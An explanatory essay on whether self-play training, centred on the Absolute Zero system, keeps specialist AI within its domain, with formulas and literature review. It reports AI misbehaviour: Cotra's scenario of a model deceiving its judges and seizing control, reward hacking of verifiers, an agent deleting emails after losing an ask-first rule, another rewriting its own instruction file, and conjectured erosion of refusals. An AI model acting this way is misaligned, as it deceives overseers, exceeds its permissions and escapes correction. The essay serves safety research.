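# Self-play and self-generated training tasks: do specialist AI systems stay within their domain?

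## Specialist systems and systems that set their own tasks

In self-play, an AI system learns from opponents or problems supplied by its own copies or roles. The method became widely known when DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Researchers have since applied it to language models, which write small puzzles, often short computer programs, and then try to solve them. This way, people supply less of the training material and decide less of what the system practises.

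That loss of control matters for a proposal by several authors in AI safety that developers build specialists rather than general agents. Specialist training prepares a system for one kind of work and limits its tasks, inputs and outputs to that work. General agentic training applies reinforcement learning to many kinds of long tasks in which the system acts through tools or in an environment. Self-play could let a specialist improve without a constant supply of human exercises, but it is unclear whether a system that sets its own exercises remains a specialist.

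### Learning from a checked answer

Suppose developers want to train a language model for a single task, predicting what a short program will output for a given input. The program might remove duplicates from a list and add up the remaining numbers, so that the input 2, 2, 5 gives 7. The model writes out some reasoning and then an answer. A computer runs the program and compares its output with the model's answer. A match earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that the model becomes more likely to write the kind of text that earned rewards. This process is called reinforcement learning, and in this example the model is trained using only the score, without worked solutions.

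The verifier determines whether an answer is correct. Here it is the Python interpreter and an equality test. It checks only the final value, so muddled reasoning gets the same reward as clear reasoning that reaches the same answer.

The task distribution is the stock of programs and inputs that training draws on, together with how often each kind comes up. If nine programs in ten sort lists, the model mostly practises sorting lists. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, write the aim of such training as a single average to maximise:

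J = E[ r(y, y\*) ], with (x, y\*) drawn from D and y drawn from π(· | x)

Here x is a task, y\* is its correct answer, D is the task distribution, π is the model (treated as a rule for producing answers), y is the model's answer, and r is the reward. In ordinary training of this kind, people choose D.

D can change during training. Developers might start with three-line programs and add loops and recursion once the model can handle the short programs. This sequence or changing mix of tasks is called a curriculum. A curriculum is open-ended if it keeps producing new tasks that the system can learn from, with no fixed list and no end point.

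### Why some authors prefer specialists

Drexler (2015) made an early version of the case in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He asked how people might use very capable problem-solvers before anyone knew how to control very capable agents, and proposed separating a system's ability to learn from its knowledge. Engineers would first compress a system to the smallest version that could still learn, which would hold almost no facts about the world. (MDL stands for minimum description length, a measure of how briefly something can be specified.) They would then teach separate copies one field each, using material they had audited. They could restore a copy to a saved state after every job, so that it kept nothing from one job to the next, and restrict its inputs and outputs to the notation of its field, such as mathematical expressions.

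In this scheme, the safe system works on problems that people give it, uses the resources they assign, and finishes by delivering an answer. A theorem prover that has never encountered language or politics has little information it could use to form a plan about people. Drexler conceded that engineers could combine safe specialists into a system with effectively unconstrained abilities, and he left open where to draw the line between low-risk tools and risky agents.

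In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that optimisation lowers risk when objectives are "bounded in space, time, and scope" and the training objective penalises resource use and effects outside the task. Unneeded abilities use resources, so strong optimisation for a bounded task tends to remove them. He concluded that competencies far from a system's task focus will be "reliably absent", such as vehicle guidance in a translation system. Broad knowledge is compatible with this limit, since a translation system may need to know a great deal about the world. Open-ended learning is also compatible, since it can build skills that people later apply to bounded tasks. However, he considered learning to act in the physical world or among people riskier than gaining expertise in theorem proving or engineering design.

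The claim about absent competencies applies only when the relevant information never reached the system or training penalised the system for carrying it. Absolute Zero, the language-model system of Zhao and colleagues, meets neither condition. It starts from a model that has already learned from a very wide range of text, and its rewards depend on the tasks, the answers and their format, with no penalty for unused abilities. Drexler's argument may well hold for a small vision system trained from scratch, but it gives much weaker grounds for expecting a language model to forget everything except code.

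*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) locates the danger in systems that combine high autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), and proposes avoiding that combination as the safe limit. Aguirre's example of a capable but narrow and very controllable system is AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero. He considers a system narrow if its scope is predictable, as with a strong chess program that keeps playing chess even though no human could foresee its moves.

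Aguirre cautions that systems combining two of the properties already need major efforts to manage, and that pushing one property very hard tends to raise the others. Narrowness also gives no protection against misuse, so he would regulate an expert virology system more strictly even if it were narrow and passive.

The third proposal relies least on specialisation. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI system needs three things to escape human control: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the ability to act in the world. They say that removing any one of these would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Their design, the Scientist AI, removes goal-directedness and severely limits affordances. One component generates theories that explain the available data, and another uses those theories to estimate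 the probability of an answer to a question. The system outputs only that probability. It is not a specialist, since it may know a great deal about many fields. The limit meant to keep it safe is that it explains and predicts without preferring one outcome in the world to another.

Bengio and colleagues count a chess-playing AI, such as one trained by self-play, as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. Training by reward similarly biases a puzzle-solver towards answers that earn reward. Under their scheme, the remaining safeguards for such specialists are narrow intelligence and narrow means of action. They think people might operate narrow agents safely if the limits on capability make the remaining risk small enough, but they add that narrow systems could collude with one another.

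Each of these authors argues from how systems are designed. Whether a particular training method keeps a system within the limits they describe is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on who sets the tasks.

### Who sets the tasks

In the most familiar arrangement, people set the tasks. They collect questions with known answers, the model works through them, and a verifier marks the results. The human-curated sets that Zhao and colleagues use for comparison range from about 2,000 to 484,000 problems. The designers fix every question, every answer and the marking rule, and the model determines only how it reasons. Because the exercises are fixed, any surprise has to come from what the model learns.

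In a game, an opponent's moves can supply the training tasks. AlphaZero played against copies of itself, so nobody had to write positions for it beforehand. As the copies became stronger, the positions demanded better play. The designers still fixed the board, the legal moves and the conditions for winning, so self-play could lead to positions that no human had ever reached, but only within the same game.

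The model can also write its own training tasks, as in Absolute Zero, where one language model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a short program and an input, Python runs the program to get the correct output, and the solver tries to predict that output. A learnability reward favours tasks that the solver gets right only some of the time. The only human-written program is an optional seed, a function that returns its input unchanged.

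The designers still fix much of the setup, including the programming language (Python), the starting model and the rewards. They allow three types of task: predicting a program's output, finding an input that would produce a given output, and reconstructing a program from examples of what it does. A proposed program must run without error, return something, use no banned software packages, and give the same output when run twice. The designers also prompt the model to propose tasks that differ from earlier ones.

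These checks do not restrict what a program is about, so a valid program might sort names, compute interest on a loan or simulate the spread of a disease. When the solver has to reconstruct a program, the proposer also writes a message in ordinary language as a hint, and Zhao and colleagues place no constraint on what that message contains. The rules of Python limit the subject of a task far less than the rules of chess do, because they determine only whether a program will run.

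A system's output format can also limit it to its domain. A chess system that can produce only legal moves cannot answer a medical question, however its weights change. Drexler proposed this kind of restriction when he suggested interfaces in the notation of a single field. A language model with specialised training, such as training on code, can still accept and produce any text.

### Three senses of leaving a domain

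People who worry that a specialist system will "leave its domain" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

**The proposed tasks change subject.** Suppose the proposer in the running example starts with programs that sort numbers and, thousands of tasks later, mostly writes programs that model chemical reactions, with hints that explain the chemistry. The checks in Absolute Zero would accept these tasks as long as the programs ran properly. This change would breach the limit in Drexler's later work, because the designers would no longer have bounded the task's scope.

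Zhao and colleagues trained two seven-billion-parameter models only on coding tasks that the models proposed themselves, then tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. Average scores rose by 10.9 percentage points for the model that started from a general base and by 15.2 for the one that started from a base already specialised in code. Models that other researchers had trained on human-curated coding problems gained 0.65 points on average. The improvement in mathematics is evidence against a simple expectation that abilities outside the training tasks will decline. It is less clear that training created the mathematical ability, because both starting models could already solve some of the problems, and practice in careful step-by-step work may have helped them use existing skill.

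**The conduct changes.** Conduct is what a system does with its abilities, including which requests it refuses, which actions it takes and what it writes in its reasoning. When Zhao and colleagues applied their method to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, it occasionally produced reasoning that they found concerning, which they called the "uh-oh moment" and presented as a warning and an illustration. Without a count of similar passages before training, nobody can tell whether self-play caused them, but they are examples of a change that a test of coding or mathematics would miss. Changes in conduct bear most directly on the worries of Aguirre and of Bengio and colleagues, who care about what a system may do or pursue as well as what it knows.

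A system's training tasks and its abilities can change independently because different parts of the training process govern them. Practising only code can also improve a model's mathematics, since it uses the same weights for both. Tasks on a new subject, however, may not teach the model about that subject. A solver can trace a program about loan interest line by line, just as it traces one that sorts numbers, and learn nothing about finance. The log of proposed tasks would then include a new topic, but scores on a finance test might not change.

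A model's conduct can change independently of the tasks it practises and its skill at them. In the running example, the reward depends on the final answer and its format, so the content of the reasoning can change without affecting the score. The model could keep practising the same kind of program with the same success while its reasoning became more hostile. It could also become much better at mathematics while refusing exactly the same harmful requests as before.

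## The argument that open-ended curricula bring back the risks of general agents

The case for specialist systems assumes that people keep the systems' work narrow. In May 2025, soon after Zhao and colleagues released Absolute Zero, a LessWrong forum member posting as alapmi asked what happens to safety without that assumption. Alapmi wrote that earlier methods of training language models assume a fixed environment and let people shape the rewards. In Absolute Zero, the agent generates its own tasks, and alapmi described it as "a learner that autonomously expands its own task distribution".

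The worry behind this question has six steps. Several authors have argued for parts of it, mostly with other systems in mind.

1. A specialist is safe because people chose its tasks and kept them within one field.
2. A system that proposes its own tasks takes over that choice.
3. The proposer's reward favours tasks that are new and learnable, and adds nothing for staying in the field.
4. In a rich environment, a steady supply of new and learnable tasks spreads to more and more subjects. (Empirical.)
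5. Practice on many subjects builds general abilities. (Empirical.)
6. Training general abilities by rewarding outcomes carries the known risks of general agents. (Partly empirical.)

Anyone can check steps 2 and 3 by reading a system's training code and prompts. Checking steps 4 and 5 requires logs of proposed tasks and tests of the trained model. Step 6 can be only partly checked, because people can observe how current agents behave, but the most serious risks concern much more capable systems.

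Step 1 simplifies the case for specialists. Drexler also restricts a system's inputs and outputs, Aguirre restricts its autonomy, and Bengio and colleagues restrict its goals and means of action. A system that chose its own exercises could still be subject to all of these limits.

### Giving up the choice of tasks

The method is meant to let the model set its own exercises. Zhao and colleagues argue that good exercises written by people are scarce, and that an AI that surpassed human intelligence might learn little from them. Developers who use the method get exercises that can become harder as the model improves, but they no longer choose each one.

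In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) explain why a trade like this makes safety harder. They draw on artificial life, which studies evolution and other lifelike processes in software. They distinguish directed search, where a developer writes down a goal and optimises for it, from open-ended search, where the developer sets up conditions from which complex and varied things may emerge.

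They distinguish the experimenter's ideal objective, which normally includes not harming anyone, from the explicit incentives, meaning what the algorithm rewards. A system that can itself learn may also acquire agent incentives, which are whatever it comes to pursue in practice. In directed search, developers usually reward what they want, so someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the explicit incentive is more like a guess about which pressures will eventually produce something good.

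Ecoffet and colleagues' main example is biological evolution. Evolution directly favoured only survival and reproduction, but human intelligence emerged as one of its many products. Humans also acquired desires of their own, such as hunger, which helped their ancestors reproduce but now contribute to deaths from obesity. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that indirect incentives are harder to control, so safety problems may be more challenging in open-ended search than in directed search.

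Absolute Zero combines the two. It rewards the solver for correct answers, which is close to its designers' goal of a model that reasons better. It rewards the proposer for tasks of intermediate difficulty, on the theory that such tasks will improve the solver. The proposer gets the same reward for a program about loan interest as for one that sorts numbers if both are equally hard for the solver. The analysis of Ecoffet and colleagues therefore fits the proposer much better than the solver.

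How much control the designers lose also depends on how predictable the search is. Ecoffet and colleagues note that small changes at the start of an open-ended process can have large effects later, but they think there may be regularities that designers could exploit. They cite the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who imagined replaying the history of life and argued that human-level intelligence would probably not arise a second time. The evidence since then has been mixed. Developers can actually run the equivalent experiment on a proposer. If ten training runs from the same starting model end with similar kinds of task, the designers can anticipate the drift even though they did not choose it.

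Ecoffet and colleagues also imagine two societies developing the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything, including findings that make weapons easier to build. In the other, a central agency assigns the research and restricts what scientists tell each other, which would greatly slow progress. They do not claim to know how to get most of the benefit of free research with little of the risk. A specialist that proposes its own tasks is one attempt at a compromise, because it chooses freely within a fixed field. This works only if something other than the proposer's reward keeps the field fixed.

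In the LessWrong thread about Zhao and colleagues, one commenter agreed that giving an AI so much control over its training was very problematic. The commenter thought people would mostly be left with controlling its sensors and actuators, through which it interacts with the physical world. Another commenter attributed the problem to learning from a reward signal instead of from human data, not to the AI's control over its tasks. This commenter expected oversight methods that treat a model as a black box, such as planting a few opportunities for misbehaviour among its real tasks, to work about as well as before.

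This reply is an objection to step 2. If it is correct, a model trained by reward on human-curated coding problems should show the same changes in conduct as one that writes its own problems, provided that the rewards and the amount of training match. But the reply also undermines step 1, because if the risk comes from reward, choosing tasks carefully never made the specialist safe. It would therefore do little to help advocates of specialists.

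The reply may also separate reward and task choice too sharply. A verifier can have flaws that only certain tasks expose. A fixed list of problems exposes a limited number of these flaws, and developers can inspect the list beforehand. A proposer keeps generating new tasks, some of which may expose a flaw that nobody anticipated, and the solver will then earn reward for exploiting it. The harm in that case comes from the reward signal, but letting the proposer choose tasks freely makes it more likely.

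### New tasks within an old subject

The claim that tasks will spread to other subjects depends on what counts as a new task. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal definition. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as aircraft designs, game strategies or programs. An observer studies the artifacts so far and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the artifact at time T after seeing every artifact up to time t, and let E be the average over any randomness in the system.

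The sequence is novel if:

for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T such that E[ ℓ(t, T′) ] > E[ ℓ(t, T) ]

In words, if the observer stops learning at any moment, there will always be a later artifact that is harder to predict than the ones before it. The sequence is learnable if:

for every t < t′ < T, E[ ℓ(t′, T) ] < E[ ℓ(t, T) ]

This means that seeing more of the history makes a given future artifact easier to predict. A system is open-ended for that observer if its output meets both conditions.

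Hughes and colleagues use a television to show why they require both novelty and learnability. A set that shows random noise is learnable for a while, but once the observer knows the statistics of the noise, nothing new is left. If someone keeps switching the set to unrelated kinds of noise, each change is a surprise, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so the output is not learnable.

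Neither condition refers to subject matter, and Hughes and colleagues cite AlphaGo as an open-ended system that remained narrow. Its artifacts are the successive strategies it produced during training, which included winning moves that professionals would rarely have played. People who studied AlphaGo's play improved their results against it, and further training produced strategies that could beat them again. All of this happened within the rules of Go. Hughes and colleagues write that this kind of self-play cannot by itself discover science or technology that requires combining insights from distant fields.

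So an open-ended curriculum can stay inside a domain indefinitely, and step 4 depends on its condition that the environment is rich. Hughes and colleagues also describe AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained on automatically selected tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. The world allowed 25 billion task variants, but novelty began to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited richness of the task space and the size of the agent's neural network. Evidently, a very large number of tasks can be variations on a limited set of themes.

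Python programs can represent far more than positions in Go or games in AdA's world. Language models also have knowledge that earlier open-ended systems lacked. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model trained on vast amounts of human text has learned something about what people find interesting and can produce variations on existing examples. They see this as a way to direct open-ended search towards discoveries that matter to people, and they want the result to be general. For a developer who wants a specialist, this knowledge is a concern, because the proposer can draw on what it has learned about finance, medicine and many other subjects.

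A proposer that has the material may still have no reason to use it. A learnability reward depends on how often the solver succeeds, whereas the definition of open-endedness by Hughes and colleagues depends on how well an observer can predict what comes next. A proposer can therefore earn a high reward without producing anything novel under that definition. In the running example, it could write the same sorting program with ever longer lists. The solver would keep getting some of them wrong, but a person who had read the first hundred tasks could predict the next thousand. Whether the tasks spread to new subjects depends on whether changing the subject is an easier way to reach the right difficulty than lengthening an old task, and on how strongly the prompts encourage variety.

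A further difficulty is that the definition depends on who the observer is. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse may find the designs new but cannot learn from them, an engineering student finds them new and can learn from them, and a superintelligent alien may understand them without finding them new. They add that a superhuman AI, with fewer memory limits than people, might judge its own output open-ended after humans could no longer follow it. They argue that, for safety, human observers have to come first. In self-play, the reward measures what the solver can learn from, so a curriculum could remain well suited to the solver long after the people reviewing it had lost track of what the tasks were teaching.

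### Safety tests that go out of date

If the tasks do spread, a safety test covers a shrinking part of what the system does. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the safety of an open-ended system depends on time, so that a single check before deployment cannot establish it. They adopt the definition of open-endedness by Hughes and colleagues and add a measure of harm. Let h(A) be the harm that an artifact A would cause, and M(t) what an observer has learned by time t. The estimated risk of A is then:

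R(t, A) = E[ h(A) | M(t) ]

The observer accepts A as safe if R(t, A) is no greater than a threshold ε. Certification fails if there are times t < t′ < t\* such that:

R(t, A′) ≤ ε and R(t, A\*) > ε

where A′ is the artifact from time t′ and A\* is the later one from time t\*. An evaluator who approves the system because A′ looks safe has then approved a system that goes on to produce something unacceptable. Sheth and colleagues give the example of an AI that makes a series of scientific discoveries. Most may be harmless, and one may make it easier to create a dangerous biological agent. At the beginning, nobody can say which discoveries will come later.

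The formula defines what it means for a certificate to fail, but whether one does fail depends on the system. A future artifact can be very hard to predict and still be harmless. AlphaGo's strategies could only place stones on a board, so the harm stayed near zero however surprising the play became. Sheth and colleagues similarly say that novelty and learnability alone do not imply a failure of alignment, meaning agreement with human values, and that showing such a failure requires a separate account of what people value. The danger of an outdated certificate therefore depends on how much harm the range of possible tasks allows.

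The risk also depends on whether the system keeps changing after it is tested. Absolute Zero, as published, trains for a time and then stops, so developers can test the finished model before they release it. A test during training could go out of date, but the finished weights don't change. The problem is much more serious for a system that keeps setting itself tasks and learning from them while people use it. *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on why alignment is technically hard, predicts that future AIs, unlike current language models, will be capable of open-ended autonomous learning, and treats this as a separate source of severe problems.

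Sheth and colleagues contrast open-ended systems with conventional reinforcement learning, where a fixed reward gives people some basis for predicting behaviour because high-reward outcomes are more likely. Absolute Zero keeps part of this safeguard, since its rules for rewarding answers stay fixed while its tasks change. Sheth and colleagues allow for such cases by placing systems on a continuum from static to fully open-ended, and they expect the risks to be weaker in partly adaptive systems.

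### Whether variety builds general ability

The fullest defence of step 5, Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, is about tasks that people choose. Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, to do a scientist's work at a computer. Alex first learns to predict many kinds of data and to imitate human actions. Magma then trains Alex by reinforcement learning on a wide variety of difficult tasks, including mathematics problems, games, software and business advice, with rewards from human judges and automatic scores.

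Cotra expects varied training to produce general ability because variety makes shortcuts such as memorisation impractical. A model that only has to predict wedding announcements in the *New York Times* could memorise every sentence it has seen, but one that has to predict many kinds of text very accurately cannot memorise them all. It does better by learning how people think and how causes lead to effects, and it can then use that understanding in situations that never came up in training. She contrasts this with OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which played the video games Dota and StarCraft and which, she says, arguably memorised large numbers of move sequences and low-level tactics.

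Cotra's account supports the claim that training on varied tasks produces general abilities, but she says little about whether a proposer would generate varied tasks. Magma's engineers design the curriculum so that Alex will cope with new problems, and Cotra expects them to include tasks that promote long-range planning. A proposer of short coding puzzles is not built for either purpose. Cotra also assumes that this kind of training scales far enough to produce a transformative system, and says that the method may not work at all.

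A commenter in the thread about Zhao and colleagues' work questioned whether a large supply of tasks matters much. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers usually uses 10,000 to 100,000 examples. The commenter cited a paper in which, by the commenter's account, researchers repeated just one or two questions for up to 2,000 training steps and came close to the results of training on 1,000 to 8,000 examples. The commenter thought that finding many checkable tasks without a particular aim might be unimportant, but that generating or selecting tasks for a particular purpose could still be a source of key abilities.

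If one question works almost as well as thousands, the variety of the tasks cannot explain most of the improvement. More likely, training makes the model more reliable at using abilities it already had. This weakens the case that a broad curriculum produces broad ability, at least over short training runs. But the one-question result does not show what would happen if a proposer kept finding harder problems for much longer, as the argument about open-ended curricula describes.

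The same finding creates a problem for specialist systems. If practice on a single question can improve performance on many others, then restricting a model's training tasks does not confine its abilities to those tasks. Developers could limit a curriculum to sorting programs and still produce a model that was better at other things. Step 5 would then be wrong about the role of breadth, and step 1 about the protection that a narrow set of tasks provides.

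Commenters in the thread also disagreed about whether this kind of training creates new abilities. One cited a paper suggesting that a trained model cannot do better than its starting model if the starting model gets about 400 attempts at each problem. On that reading, training mostly helps a model find on its first attempt an answer it could already find in many. The commenter added that the result might only show that training makes answers less diverse. Another cited work from Nvidia as evidence that training does create new abilities, but a third replied that Nvidia's data did not support that. The third commenter accepted that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it could not solve at all before, if they are simple enough, but doubted that current methods do so for more interesting problems.

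### Correct answers and actions in the world

Cotra then argues that general ability leads to loss of control. As training proceeds, she expects Alex to learn that it is a machine learning model, how its training works and how the people who judge it think. Those people make systematic mistakes, so deceiving them sometimes earns more reward than honesty. A capable planner that understands this will appear safe in every test and deceive people when that earns more reward. Once many copies of Alex work in the outside world and people can no longer follow the details, seizing control becomes the best way to secure high reward or to achieve most other goals.

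She argues that this outcome is more likely than not if companies race to build the most powerful models they can, the training method scales far enough, and companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. She uses the first and third assumptions to examine what would happen without stronger precautions, and does not claim that they are true.

Much of this mechanism is missing from a system that solves coding puzzles. Alex gains from deception because people decide its rewards and can be misled. Absolute Zero checks answers by running Python, so a wrong answer gets no reward even if it would impress a human judge. The solver could still get reward by exploiting a fault in the verifier, but finding one does not require understanding human psychology. The puzzles are also short, and solving them does not involve gaining resources or acting over long periods. Cotra's argument would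 apply more directly if the tasks included work that people judge, or work with tools and long-term goals.

The forum post *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* argues that the danger begins earlier, with the use of reinforcement learning (RL) to make models more capable. In the author's view, a model that only imitates human text has no reason to plan ahead or lie strategically, and is under little pressure to exceed human ability. Rewarding a model for solving hard problems removes all of these protections. Planning helps the model earn reward, human performance is no longer a natural stopping point, and the written reasoning may stop showing how the model reached its answer, because only the final result is rewarded. The author uses "open-ended RL" to mean any training that raises capabilities by rewarding success on complex problems, including problems that people wrote.

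One commenter on the post replied that companies were using reinforcement learning to get correct answers to questions, not to accomplish things in the world, so the usual concerns about general agents were "not fully in play". The commenter did not claim that the approach was safe. A sufficiently capable model becomes an agent when someone gives it tools and a prompt to keep pursuing a goal, and the commenter expected people to do this because they want systems that do their work for them.

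The post's author agreed that training on real-world goals is far more dangerous than training on mathematics, but replied that strategic thinking also helps with difficult mathematics and code. Another critic saw no theoretical reason to think reinforcement learning is more dangerous than other methods, except that it works better and so increases capabilities faster.

The best objection to step 6, as it applies to Absolute Zero, is that answering differs from acting. A model that predicts the output of a short program gets no practice at obtaining access, recovering from interruptions or influencing people. But it may gain a general reasoning skill that others can later use in an agent. The objection therefore holds only while the model is both trained and used as a specialist. It is weakest for a language model, which developers can connect to tools without further training.

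Sheth and colleagues use 2026 reports about OpenClaw, an AI agent system, to show what can go wrong once a model acts through tools. In one case, an agent working through a user's email inbox had been told to ask before acting. When its working memory filled up, the software that compressed the memory dropped this instruction, and the agent began deleting emails. The user could not stop it remotely. In another case, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour, and people noticed only two weeks later. An agent that works for long periods can evidently lose or rewrite the instructions that restrain it and still be able to act. Neither report describes a model that trained on tasks it generated itself, so the cases illustrate the risks of general agents but give no evidence that training on such tasks leads to those risks.

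### A change of conduct inside the domain

A commenter in the thread about Zhao and colleagues' work conjectured that training could change the solver's conduct even if the tasks never left coding. The proposer learns to write tasks that are hard but possible for the solver. Most coding tasks are ethically neutral, but some involve hacking or insecure code, and a task's wording can suggest that the answer will help someone do harm. Such tasks might be hard because the solver tends to object to them, and the proposer might learn to write them for that reason. The solver would then earn reward by overcoming its objections, and this change might spread to other behaviour. The commenter based this last step on emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated ways.

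The conjecture requires only a proposer that searches for difficult tasks and a solver whose refusals are one source of difficulty. It does not require the tasks to spread to other fields or general abilities to grow, which are the two steps that critics can most easily dispute.

This scenario has other requirements, however. If the solver refused every such task, the proposer would receive no reward for writing them, because a learnability reward requires some successes. The solver would have to refuse only occasionally, or its refusals would have to weaken enough to allow a few correct answers. A starting model with little safety training would also have few refusals to lose. Two of the three types of task in Absolute Zero require the solver only to work out the output or input of an existing program. A model can work out what malicious code would return without helping anyone to use it,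 so the solver may refuse few of these tasks.

Tasks that ask the solver to reconstruct a program from examples fit the conjecture better. The solver has to write code, and the proposer adds a plain-language hint, where a harmful purpose could appear. To look for the effect, a developer could sort the proposed tasks by whether their code or wording suggests harm, then track how often the solver attempts and solves each group during training. If the conjecture is right, the harmful-looking tasks should become more common while the solver still refuses some of them, and its refusals should then decline faster than its skill at comparable neutral tasks improves.

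## What the training algorithm permits

Two claims in the argument about open-ended curricula can be checked against a system's design: that the proposer takes over the choice of tasks, and that its reward adds nothing for staying in the field. Both are true of the Absolute Zero Reasoner, the system in which Zhao and colleagues tried out the general Absolute Zero scheme. They published its prompts, checks and settings. However, they also built in limits that rule out some kinds of task.

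### Three tasks from one program

Every task in the system comes from a triplet of a program, an input and the output Python returns when it runs the program on that input. In the running example, the program adds up the distinct numbers in a list, so the input 2, 2, 5 gives the output 7. Each type of task hides a different part of the triplet.

In a deduction task, the solver receives the program and the input and predicts the output. In an abduction task, it receives the program and the output, 7, and has to find an input that produces it. Many lists would work, including one that contains only the number 7, so the verifier runs the program on the solver's input and checks that the result is 7 rather than requiring the original list.

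In an induction task, the solver writes the program. The proposer takes an existing program and supplies a set of inputs (ten in the published example) and a message to the solver. Python computes the outputs. The solver sees the message and half of the input-output pairs, and its program must also give the right outputs for the hidden half, so a program that merely lists the answers the solver has seen will fail.

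### One round of training

Before training begins, the starting model fills a buffer, a store of past tasks. Its first prompt contains one example, the optional identity-function seed. The model writes programs and inputs until the buffer holds four times as many triplets as a training batch, or 256 for a batch of 64. The early curriculum is therefore almost entirely what the starting model writes when prompted for a hard programming puzzle.

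Each round of training then has five steps:

1. For deduction and abduction, the proposer receives six past triplets, picked at random, and writes a new program and input. For induction, it receives one stored program and writes inputs and a message.
2. Python runs the proposals and discards those that fail its checks. Every valid task goes into the buffer, whatever reward it later earns.
3. The solver attempts each new task eight times, which gives an estimate of its success rate.
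4. The solver answers a batch of tasks for its own training. If the proposer has produced too few valid tasks, older ones from the buffer fill the gaps.
5. The training algorithm updates the model's weights using the rewards from both roles.

Since one model plays both roles, practice at proposing also changes the solver, and practice at solving also changes the proposer. The update compares each reward r with the average μ for the same role and type of task, and divides the difference by the standard deviation σ, which measures how widely those rewards vary:

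A = (r − μ) / σ

The model becomes more likely to write similar text when A is positive and less likely when A is negative. If the deduction tasks in a batch have an average reward of 0.5, a task with a reward of 0.25 has a negative A, so the proposer becomes less likely to write similar tasks even though the reward is above zero.

Many developers who train language models this way add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Zhao and colleagues left it out. They limited the size of each update, but nothing in the method keeps the proposer's tasks close to the ones it wrote at the beginning.

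The buffer gives past tasks some influence over new ones. At the start, with 256 triplets in the buffer and 64 proposals of a given type per round, each triplet appears in 1.5 prompts per round on average. That figure falls as the buffer grows. One stray program about chemistry would soon have little effect, but if the proposer wrote many of them, they would make up a growing share of the examples it learns from. The prompt's instruction to write something different from the examples works against this influence.

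### The objective

Zhao and colleagues write the aim of the whole process as a single quantity to maximise:

J(θ) = E[ r\_propose(τ, π) + λ · r\_solve(y, y\*) ]

where z ~ p(z), τ ~ π\_propose(· | z), (x, y\*) ~ f(· | τ), y ~ π\_solve(· | x)

The sign ~ means "sampled from", and E is the average over all the sampling. θ stands for the weights of the model π. The proposer receives a context z, in practice a task type and some past triplets, and writes a proposal τ. The Python environment f turns a valid proposal into a question x with a correct answer y\*, and the solver gives its answer y. The number λ sets how much the solver's reward counts relative to the proposer's.

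The proposer and the Python environment thus generate the task distribution D together. A developer who wanted to keep the tasks within a field could still add a limit to the proposer's context, to the function that accepts or rejects proposals, or to the proposer's reward.

### What the proposer earns

In the general scheme, the proposer's reward should reflect how much the model would improve by practising a task. Measuring that directly would be expensive, so the Absolute Zero Reasoner uses the solver's success rate as a substitute. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward is:

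r\_propose = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

r\_propose = 1 − s otherwise

If one of eight attempts at a task succeeds, the proposer earns a reward of 0.875, and if two succeed, it earns 0.75. It earns nothing if all eight succeed, because the task is too easy, or if all eight fail, because the task may be impossible. A proposal that fails Python's checks counts as badly formatted and earns −1.

Zhao and colleagues write that tasks of "moderate difficulty" earn the most, but under their formula the highest reward goes to the hardest task that the solver can still solve. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) tests a variant that fits the description better. For partly solved tasks, its reward is 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, which is highest when the solver's success rate, s, is 0.5. The variant slightly lowered final accuracy in the paper's test.

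| Successes in eight attempts | Reward in the Absolute Zero Reasoner | Reward in the variant by Chae and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

The mismatch between the text and the formula is smaller than it looks, because the proposer cannot choose the number of successes. It can only write a task that the solver has some probability p of solving. If the eight attempts are independent, the average reward for such a task is:

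(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

The second term accounts for the times when all eight attempts fail and the proposer gets nothing. The proposer's average reward is highest, at about 0.65, when p is about 0.26, meaning the solver gets the problem right about a quarter of the time. A task that the solver gets right once in a hundred attempts has an average reward of only about 0.07, because the solver usually fails all eight times.

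People may also run the method slightly differently from the published formula. *CompassPlay* (2026), which modifies the same training loop, describes a fixed penalty in the coding loop for tasks that the solver always or never solves. Under either rule, a task that the solver sometimes solves earns a higher reward than one it always or never solves.

### Two subjects, one reward

Suppose the proposer writes two deduction tasks. One program reverses the words in a sentence and counts the vowels. The other uses a simple epidemic model to calculate how many people are infected after ten days. Both programs run properly, and the solver predicts the right output in two of eight attempts for each, so each task earns the proposer a reward of 0.75. The update compares both rewards with the same average because it groups tasks by type, not by subject. The algorithm therefore reinforces writing either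 kind of program equally.

This is true of any two valid tasks of the same type, because the reward depends on a task only through s and has no term for the domain.

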